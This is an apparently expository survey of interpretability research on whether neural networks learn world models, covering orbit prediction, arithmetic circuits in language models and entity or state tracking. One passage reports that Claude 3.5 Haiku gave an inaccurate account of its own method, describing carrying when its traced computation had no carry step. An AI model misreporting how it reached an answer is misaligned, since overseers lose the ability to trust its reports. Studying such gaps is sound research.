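Vafa and colleagues could say more about what the networks used instead of the full state for the walker and for Othello. On a scale where 1 means that a network separates different Othello boards perfectly, their fine-tuned transformer scored 0.46 for pairs of boards that allowed the same next moves and 0.63 for pairs that allowed different ones. The walker's three inner squares, which all permit every move, produced a similar gap. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board, the networks often produced boards that had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right moves. Next-token training rewards a network for distinguishing states only as far as they lead to different continuations. The Manhattan network's overlapping features were similarly grouped by legal turns.

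These results don't contradict the Othello edits, which showed that a network can compute its moves from a board. A hundred examples may be too few to connect that board to a new output. Earlier training did raise accuracy, from 75.4% to 95.6%, when the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more discs. The analysis of permitted moves covers only the walker and Othello, so it doesn't explain the false forces.

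### Bins, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the missing forces to three design choices. The first is the division of space into bins. Each bin starts with a random embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant ones. In Vafa and colleagues' released network, a linear probe recovered the bins' coordinates from their embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, roughly twice Jupiter's distance from the sun.

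Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate distances can't compute 1/r². That goes a little too far, since the transformer's precise forecasts imply that it has accurate positions in some form, perhaps one that a linear probe of the embeddings misses. But the bins clearly make learning harder. In small experiments with sine waves, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

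where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Using raw coordinates as input avoids the problem but lets small errors grow, because each forecast becomes part of the input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried raw coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to forecast from inaccurate positions. With the best amount of noise, raw coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins at every dataset size.

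With these two changes, the network learned Kepler's solution. When it could attend to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the axes of the ellipse and the direction of the planet's closest approach with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. The third change limited the network to the last two positions, which raised the R² for the force to about 0.999 and lowered it for the ellipse to about 0.9. Context lengths between 2 and 100 gave intermediate results. The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts, so training for accuracy alone would not favor Newton's solution here. Its forecasts were better apparently because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

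Liu and colleagues fixed GM at 1 in all their orbits. The last position alone then determines the acceleration, and the last two are in principle enough to work out the whole ellipse. Both networks therefore had the information for both descriptions but computed different things from it. If the star's mass varies, as it did in the original data, two positions no longer determine the next one, and a network would need at least a third to estimate M.

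Limiting the network's memory to two positions also favors a Newtonian solution. It prevents the network from averaging over a long record, which is the main advantage of Kepler's method, and it matches the form of Newton's equation. But it gives the network no information about the inverse-square law, which the network had to learn from the orbits. Together, the two papers show that a network can make very accurate forecasts with a Keplerian representation, a Newtonian one, or one from which fine-tuning recovers neither Newton's law nor the Newtonian state. Fairly small changes to the input and training can determine which one develops.

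### Whether the forces and ellipses are used

Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and didn't edit the quantities they found. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) suggests that a probe can find a quantity the network doesn't use. Liao and Cao trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, including a planet under an inverse-square force. In the planet network, a linear probe recovered the orbit's energy with an R² of 0.80. They then replaced the energy value in the activations with the value from a different state. The resulting change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.02 with the change in energy, so the network didn't seem to use that value.

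An orbit's energy determines the length of its ellipse when the masses are known. The long-memory network might likewise represent the ellipse without using it to forecast. But Liao and Cao's edit could have missed copies of the energy stored elsewhere in the activations. Their network also received the planet's full state, which made the energy redundant.

Researchers have found positive evidence in a simpler system, the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on this system. When researchers edited the transformer's representation of the matrix that gives the system's next state from its current one, the predictions shifted in the direction the formula required.

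Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested whether models that forecast better also predict forces better. They trained transformers about the size of Vafa and colleagues' on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned them on 25 force labels for each of 16 test orbits. The last column gives the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

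| Network | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Same, plus an objective for predicting how activations change over time | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative positions, plus a module that compares pairs of bodies | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The network with the best forecasts had the least accurate force directions. Hidden masses can't explain this, because the force always points from the planet to the star and the input contains both positions. The force scores come from a single training run of each network, so their exact order may not hold. But linear probes also recovered almost nothing of the planets' acceleration from the last three networks without fine-tuning. All four networks kept the 7,000 bins and the long memory that Liu and colleagues blame. Liu and colleagues did not test whether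 their Newtonian network would learn new force tasks more easily.

### From orbits to general language models

The transformers in these experiments could learn a law only from the coordinates, whereas general language models are also trained on physics textbooks. The transformers' failure to recover Newton's law is therefore weak evidence about whether a general model can state or apply it. Good forecasts are ambiguous evidence of a learned law in general models too, because the ambiguity doesn't depend on the size of the network. The effects of bins and memory might also carry over, because general models also turn numbers into tokens and process long contexts, but the orbit experiments don't test this.

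An early version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a small test of three general models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five simulated solar systems, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Symbolic regression on their answers gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. Neither formula includes distance, but in some of the five systems the force hardly changed along the recorded path, so a formula based on mass alone could fit much of the data.

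*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines the internal activations of pretrained language models as they continue the trajectories of physical systems. The models' forecasts improved when they were given a longer record of the trajectory, and their residual streams came to correlate with the system's energy. As in Liao and Cao's experiment, though, the models may not use this information.

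A general model can also reason about data at length before it answers, which the orbit transformers could not. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated observations of a sun, a planet like Mars and a pole star, disguised as measurements from a "nanocircuit". Over 67 minutes it considered a sun-centred arrangement of circles but never reached ellipses. This was one informal trial, and Panchekha suspects he may have made the problem too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

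## Arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test for general language models because its rules are short and anyone can check the answers. The school method of addition works for numbers of any length, using a table of 100 one-digit sums and an instruction to work from right to left, carrying a one whenever a column reaches ten. A look-up table for adding two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries of about 7.6 bits each. At the storage rate that Morris and colleagues measured, the whole table would fit in about 21,000 parameters. A table for two ten-digit numbers needs about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, more than any network can hold. Sums like 2 + 2 appear in text far more often than sums like 6,847 + 2,915, so a model could memorise the common ones without having a method for the rest. To find out whether a model has memorised sums or learned a method, researchers have examined its activations as it adds,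 or given it longer numbers.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account of how a language model computes a single sum comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Researchers trained a second network to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers. This network splits activations into features, as the sparse autoencoders in the maze experiments do. The researchers then traced which features influenced one another when the model completed "calc: 36+59=".

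One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together make it the most probable answer. The estimate can be off by up to four without changing the result.

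The feature for 6 and 9 acts as one entry in a small table of one-digit sums. The network needs a step like this because a feature that only adds a contribution from each number cannot be active exactly when the sum is 5. Such a feature is active when p + q is above zero, where p is the contribution from the first number and q is the contribution from the second. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) are both positive. These two inputs have the same total as p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of those must also be positive, and the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem, and later features can combine them.

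To test the account, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the match with 9 + 9 in the first case may be partly luck. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

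The model also uses the 6-and-9 feature outside written sums. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. The feature helps the model predict that year in a citation, where a stored answer to "36+59=" would be of no use. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The traced computation has no carry step. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned a mechanism for doing it. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

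### Heuristics in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that produce answers in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B. They tested the four basic operations on numbers that fit in a single token, as in "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that matter, they replaced one component's activations with those from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers fixed everything else at its average activation, these parts retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

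About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a correct result, and the researchers classified 91% of these as heuristics. One neuron becomes active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Some others respond when the first number is even, and others when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division. For 226 − 68, if one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8 and a third those of numbers from 140 to 165, only 158 has its score raised by all three, so no single neuron has to identify it as the answer.

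Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. The drop was smaller on other problems. Accuracy stayed well above zero because several types of heuristic support each answer. In Pythia, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

Llama3-8B had more matching neurons, on average, for problems it got wrong than for those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics does not explain the models' mistakes. But these neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support when the model was wrong. Some neurons fail to respond to a number they should cover, or raise the correct answer's score too little. Nikankin and colleagues also found that Pythia's heuristics accumulated gradually during training. They saw no sign of the switch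 from a table to a rule that occurs in modular addition, but their earliest checkpoint was already fairly good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier table.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the representation of the numbers themselves. They gave three models every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In all three, nine coordinates captured much of what the activations for a number a contribute to addition. One is a itself. The others are

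cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair places the number on a circle, and the number completes one turn each time it increases by T. A circle combined with a steadily rising line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and here four circles share one line. The proposed method of adding is the "Clock" algorithm from modular addition, which adds the two numbers' angles on each circle.

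| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

As in modular addition, several circles tell neighbouring numbers apart more reliably than one. The line distinguishes 95 from 195.

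Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this code by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and inserting the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original activations. Inserting just the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, so the helix was a better summary than a general-purpose one of the same size. Attention heads move the two helices to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

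The researchers couldn't find the step that turns two helices into the helix of their sum, though they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as modular addition. The sum's helix had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The helix was a worse summary than the nine general directions for dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

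Karkada and colleagues treat number lines, like historical years, as ordered sequences whose curved representations can arise from word co-occurrence alone. Finding curved number codes would therefore not by itself show that a network developed them for arithmetic. The evidence that models add with the helix comes from the insertions and does not depend on how the helix arose.

### Whether the accounts conflict

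Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a neuron described as a heuristic in one may be described with waves in the other. Suppose a neuron receives the input cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum, and is active only when the input exceeds 0.9. The input is 1 for sums ending in 5 and 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5 and implements the heuristic "the answer ends in 5". If the wave instead has a period of 100 and a peak at 95, the same threshold makes the neuron active for answers from 88 to 102. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves like these to the inputs of the most important neurons in GPT-J. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of performance.

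The accounts therefore mostly describe the same computation at different levels. The helix is how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics are the neurons that read and write that representation. The two paths in Haiku partly fit this picture, since the last digit corresponds to the circle with period 10 and the estimate to the line and the longest circle. But Haiku also has features for answers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which simple waves don't describe.

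Researchers disagree about how well coordinated the neurons are. Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics unrelated and conclude that the models use no robust algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that a single algorithm organises them. No one has yet found the rotation step, so the evidence supports a shared representation more strongly than a shared procedure. In Othello models, too, imperfect local rules seem to work together because they contribute to one representation of the board.

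In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues found that the models they tested stored a good deal about the numbers in a problem, such as what they are divisible by, and sometimes arranged them in a recognisable geometric pattern. But these representations tended to hold only locally and to lack robustness, which is a reason for caution about how far such codes extend.

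Haiku combines a table of last digits with an estimate of the sum, so its method is neither pure storage nor a single compact rule. A pair of last digits such as 6 and 9 occurs in 100 of the 10,000 two-digit sums, so one table entry replaces a hundred separate answers. But the entry gives only the last digit, and the model needs the estimate to get the rest of the answer. School addition also uses a small table, but it works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for every column. The experiments on short sums can't show whether a model has learned to do that.

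### Longer numbers

An estimate and a last digit determine the answer only if the estimate is less than five away from it. For a ten-digit sum, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. The helix has the same limitation, since its longest circle repeats after 100 and the higher digits depend on the imprecise line. Heuristics for particular ranges should fail outside those ranges. To add long numbers, a model therefore has to add them in pieces and carry correctly between the pieces. If it has fully learned the school method, its error rate per column should not depend on the number of columns.

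Carrying is awkward for language models because they write the leftmost digit first, before they have worked out the digits that determine its carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, handles this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. A shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, illustrates their theory. Its columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. The carry into the hundreds is the whole part of

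14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51,

which is 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues call the number 1.51 the *carry potential*. They propose that the model estimates it with some random error and then rounds down. If the typical error is 0.05, a potential of 0.98 will produce a false carry about a third of the time, while 1.51 will almost never cause trouble. As this predicts, the model's mistakes were mostly off by one and clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. Probes could often recover the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote a wrong one.

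Larger models make the same kind of mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made errors at 20 digits. Many of the errors were *close carries*, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In Wen and colleagues' terms, these are the columns where the potential is just below or just above 1.

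Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors occur largely independently. If p is the chance of an error in each close-carry column, a sum with n such columns therefore has none of these errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of columns in random numbers are close carries, so a model with a p of 2% would avoid these errors in about 68% of 100-digit sums. The other common error was misaligning the two numbers by one or more places. Together, the two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5, which made mostly misalignment errors, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end.

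Small networks fail more abruptly. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) found that models' accuracy was nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training data, then collapsed just beyond that length. They tried six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, but none removed the sudden drop. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some earlier remedies extended the range to only two or three times the training length. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), small networks trained on arithmetic with the digits 1 to 9 did not generalize to 0, although prior training on language halved the number of examples with zero they needed to learn it.

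Barman and colleagues connect this to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. No finite list of past answers can establish which rule produced them, so success on a benchmark can't show which rule a learner follows. The argument applies to people as well, and Kripke's reply was that a community corrects its members when they go wrong. Barman and colleagues also offer a more practical criterion, which is that a learner that has the rule but limited memory should get gradually worse as problems get longer instead of failing suddenly.

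By that standard, the small networks had not learned the rule. The larger models' close-carry errors look more like a general procedure with unreliable steps, although nobody outside the companies knows how many long sums were in the training data. A model may represent the right columns and carries and still round one of them the wrong way. If so, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* goes too far in arguing that a model with 95% accuracy has completely failed to understand addition. The paper's reason is that a child who understands addition never makes 2 + 2 equal 5.

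### Multiplication

Long multiplication also combines a small table with a procedure, but one that is much harder to do in one go. If a and b have digits aᵢ and bⱼ, counted from the right starting at 0, digit k of the product depends on the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus a carry from the digits to its right. For 12 × 34, the rightmost digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The next column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model must write 0 and carry 1. The leftmost column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, for a product of 408. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten one-digit products.

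Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication. With ordinary training it got less than 1% of new products right, and a 12-layer network did no better. They then trained a network of the original size on examples with the intermediate steps written out, and gradually removed the steps. By the end it multiplied with 100% accuracy without writing any steps. Its first layer computed one-digit products and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer.

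The network with ordinary training had learned the digits at the two ends but never the four most difficult ones in the middle. Adding an objective that made it predict the running sum fixed this without any written steps. A network of this size can therefore represent the procedure, but ordinary training doesn't find it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line of text. When the digit products were arranged in a two-dimensional grid, 321 parameters were enough for a network that repeats local steps. That layout supplies part of the method, so the result shows that the rule is short, but not that a language model would discover it.

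A network can also learn the multiplication table but fail at long multiplication. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network of about 10.6 million parameters that had learned to split problems such as 983 × 43 into simpler products. It got the one-digit products and the number of zeros right, but scored 0% on complete multi-digit problems because it had to add as many as nine terms in a single step at the end.

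The errors of small general models suggest that they, too, have partial information about each digit. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity (even or odd) as the right one. Errors in the higher digits were more often off by one, as with a missed carry. A code with a separate circle of period 2 could produce the parity pattern, because it can preserve a digit's parity after losing its exact value.

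### With and without written steps

At least one large model can usually multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), models had to answer immediately, and Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right when given ten examples. A table of whole products is unlikely to explain this result, because it would need 81 million entries and a model would never have seen most of them in text.

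Baherwani and colleagues note that models still do better when they write out their reasoning. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right in an informal test called *LLM Mental Math*, including products of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved the hardest of these in May 2025. The scores do not show how much of the work the models did in intermediate steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, and that every model failed at 15. Models could handle large numbers in addition, where the work grows in proportion to the number of digits. In multiplication, it grows with the square of that number.

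With a tool that runs code, a model only has to write the sum correctly and copy the result. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code. With code, its accuracy stayed close to 100% even for very long sums. Its few errors occurred when it did not use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

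## Situations described in a text

A language model can answer "36 + 59" from its weights alone, but some questions depend on a situation that only the prompt describes. Suppose a story begins with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2. Somebody then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple to Box 1. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple, although no sentence lists them together. There are about 282 million (7¹⁰) ways to distribute even ten objects among seven boxes, so a model can't have stored the answers. It must either update a record of the boxes as it reads the story or find the relevant sentences when it reaches the question.

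Researchers call this task *entity tracking*. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) review its history in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. Li, Nye and Andreas reported in 2021 that linear probes could read the states of objects from a model's activations. Kim and Schuster objected in 2023 that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases, such as objects that never move, whose location a model can copy from the opening description. On Kim and Schuster's own test, which used boxes like those above, models trained only on text failed even with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which had also trained on code, was the first to succeed. A follow-up study found the ability in open models with 13 billion parameters, but only after they had trained on 500 billion additional tokens of code.

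### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the box test was hard because it resembles a program more than a story, so they used templates to generate more natural stories. In one, Anna puts a postcard into a box, notices a scarf in a basket, moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch into the box. The reader has to say where one of the objects is. The easiest stories have one object in one place, and the hardest have four objects and four places.

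Small models are bad at answering questions directly, so the researchers also compared the probabilities of two continuations. In one, Anna later takes the object from the right place, and in the other, from a wrong place. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion.

The researchers also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story. Those who scored at least 50% got 79.3% right when they chose between two answers and 75.3% when they wrote their own. Their accuracy on written answers fell from 87.2% on the easiest stories to 65.0% on the hardest they received. The Pythia model with only 410 million parameters matched them on the two-way choice, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost perfect at every level of difficulty.

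A model might guess that a key is in a drawer because the two words often occur together. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with unlikely ones such as "volcano" and "happiness". The models gave the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower, but their accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points.

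These controls don't rule out a simpler shortcut. In every example story in the paper, the answer is the destination in the last sentence where the object moves. A model could find that sentence and copy the place without tracking anything else. Kim and Schuster's test requires the model to combine several sentences to work out what a box contains. This difference could explain part of the gap between 410 million parameters and 13 billion. The new test also doesn't settle whether training on code is necessary, since the Pythia models' training data included some.

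### Looking back for the answer

Such scores don't show how a model finds the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what two characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

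The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind to appear. The researchers call these marks *ordering IDs*. At the token "coffee", the model combines the IDs for "second character", "second object" and "second drink". When the question names Carla and the cup, their IDs reach the last token of the prompt. Attention then finds the earlier token with matching IDs and retrieves the ID for "second drink". In a further step, the model uses this ID to fetch the word "coffee".

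To test this account, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with new drinks and with the characters and objects in the opposite order. The correct answer for this story was "tea", its first drink. They then copied the activations at its last token into the original story. When they copied them at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The copied activations must therefore have contained the drink's position rather than the word. From layer 56 onwards, the same edit produced "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

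The model uses a similar process when the prompt states that Bob can observe Carla's actions. When the activations of a sentence saying he can't were replaced with those of a sentence saying he can, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink Bob would have seen. This worked in layers 10 to 23, after which the information had begun to move to the question. It is less certain exactly what the model retrieves about Carla, because the possibilities can't be told apart in stories with only two characters.

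The model in effect builds a small look-up table as it reads, but it fills the table from the prompt using a general procedure that works even for names and drinks that never occurred together in training. The evidence comes from tests of 80 stories each, all of which the model had answered correctly. In these stories nobody moves or replaces anything after filling a container.

### When objects move

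Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, process stories in which the contents of boxes change. They first tested whether the model keeps an up-to-date record of all seven boxes. At the last token before the answer, they fitted two sets of probes. One predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether the object was in the box the question was about. For objects that occurred in the story, the first set was right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). The second set was right almost 90% of the time (chance is 50%).

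Probes at the sentences that described each change couldn't recover the updated contents of the affected boxes, so the model seems to collect the information about one box only after the question. It doesn't apply the changes one layer at a time either. If it did, that box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they weren't.

The model handles putting an object into a box much as Prakash and colleagues described, but it handles removal differently. When it reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it attaches a "removed" tag to the jar, which makes "jar" less probable in the answer. Erasing the tag at the token "jar" brought the jar back into the answer. A probe could also read the removal at the box number, but erasing it there did not bring the jar back. The tag the model uses therefore marks the jar as removed without specifying the box.

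This heuristic never fails on the original test, where each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail on three kinds of story, and wrote 300 of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; somebody removes "the hat from Box 0" | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill; somebody removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
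| Somebody removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first story contains an impossible instruction, so a person might also be unsure how to interpret it, but the other two have clear answers. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two kinds of story. In the third kind, it worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model must also get the order of the two actions right. The larger model almost never failed on these stories, which suggests it has a way of taking order into account.

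### Keeping what the goal requires

A transformer can ignore most boxes because attention gives it access to the whole prompt at every step. The information it keeps at the last token may depend on the task. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* with a planning task. The prompt lists several containers and their contents, then the desired arrangement, and the model has to write the actions that produce that arrangement.

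In their example, seven objects lie in five containers, and the player stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter. The letter and a key have to come out of their containers, and a beer has to go into a crate. Different descriptions of this situation support different uses:

- The full description gives the location of every object and of the player. Someone who has it can predict the result of any action.
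- A shorter description records what each action would contribute to reaching the goal. It is enough to compare plans, but one can't recover the whole scene from it.
- The shortest description names only the next object to handle, the letter, and where it is in relation to the player. It is enough to choose the next action.

Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B solved only 3.1% and 2.1% of these problems from examples in the prompt, but 88.3% and 92.2% after fine-tuning. Li, Cao and Cheung then fitted probes for each part of each description. In the models that could do the task, the activations tended to keep information relevant to the goal and lose the rest of the scene. Models that performed near chance did not keep any level of description well.

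A probe that fails to find the complete scene may therefore show only that the task didn't require it. A successful probe can also mislead. In Othello, as the researchers point out, the legal moves reveal most of the board. A network that keeps only what it needs to predict them will still contain nearly the whole board, so the experiments can't show that it has a more general tendency to model its world.

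### Shuffled objects

Waiting for the question works well in the box stories because each sentence names the objects it moves. It works badly for a shell game, because an instruction such as "Swap the first and second cups" gives only positions, and which cups are in those positions depends on all the earlier swaps. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models on problems of this kind. Each problem was a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to give the arrangement after every step. A 1986 theorem by Barrington shows how to translate many other tracking problems, including simulating finite automata, into the five-object version.

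Someone tracking three objects that start in the order ABC would get BAC after swapping the first two, BCA after swapping the last two, CAB after moving the first to the end, and ACB after swapping the first two again. Pythia-160M, the main model in the study, has 12 layers, so like the Othello network it has too few to work through 100 actions one at a time.

Li, Guo and Andreas found that the models learned one of two faster methods. The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring actions before applying them to the objects. The first two actions combine to move the first object to the end, and the last two combine to swap the first and third objects. Combining these results gives a single action, "swap the last two", which turns ABC into ACB. Each round doubles the number of actions that a combined action covers, so seven rounds are enough for 100.

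The *parity-associative algorithm* first determines whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Moving the first object to the end takes two swaps, so the four actions in the example contain 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5, an odd number. Of the six possible orders, only BAC, ACB and CBA are an odd number of swaps away from ABC. A network can count the actions that take an odd number of swaps in a few early layers, whatever the length of the sequence. It then uses a procedure similar to the associative one to choose among the remaining three orders.

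The researchers told the methods apart by changing the first action and restoring the original activations for the beginning of the sequence. The stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected from the associative method. In models of the second type, restoring a shorter stretch recovered part of the answer but left its parity wrong. The six orders also formed a triangular prism in these models' activations, with the three even orders on one face and the three odd orders on the opposite face.

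Even the order of the training examples could affect which method a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text usually learned the associative algorithm, while those that started from random weights usually learned the other. Both types were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly, although the associative type generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the other type did.

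Both methods combine actions by rules that apply to sequences the model has never seen, though neither updates the arrangement one action at a time. They are the clearest case in this area of a model learning a procedure for tracking a changing state. The evidence covers only models trained specifically on permutations, so at most it supports a "local" world model. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use such methods for ordinary text. Tang and colleagues found no similar build-up across layers in the box stories, and suspect that naming the objects makes such a build-up unnecessary.

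### A grid that the model does not use

A prompt can also imply a structure without stating it. In 2025, Park and colleagues arranged unrelated words on a grid and gave language models a list of the words visited on a random walk over it. After enough text, the activations for the words reflected their positions on the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, then tested whether the models could use the grid.

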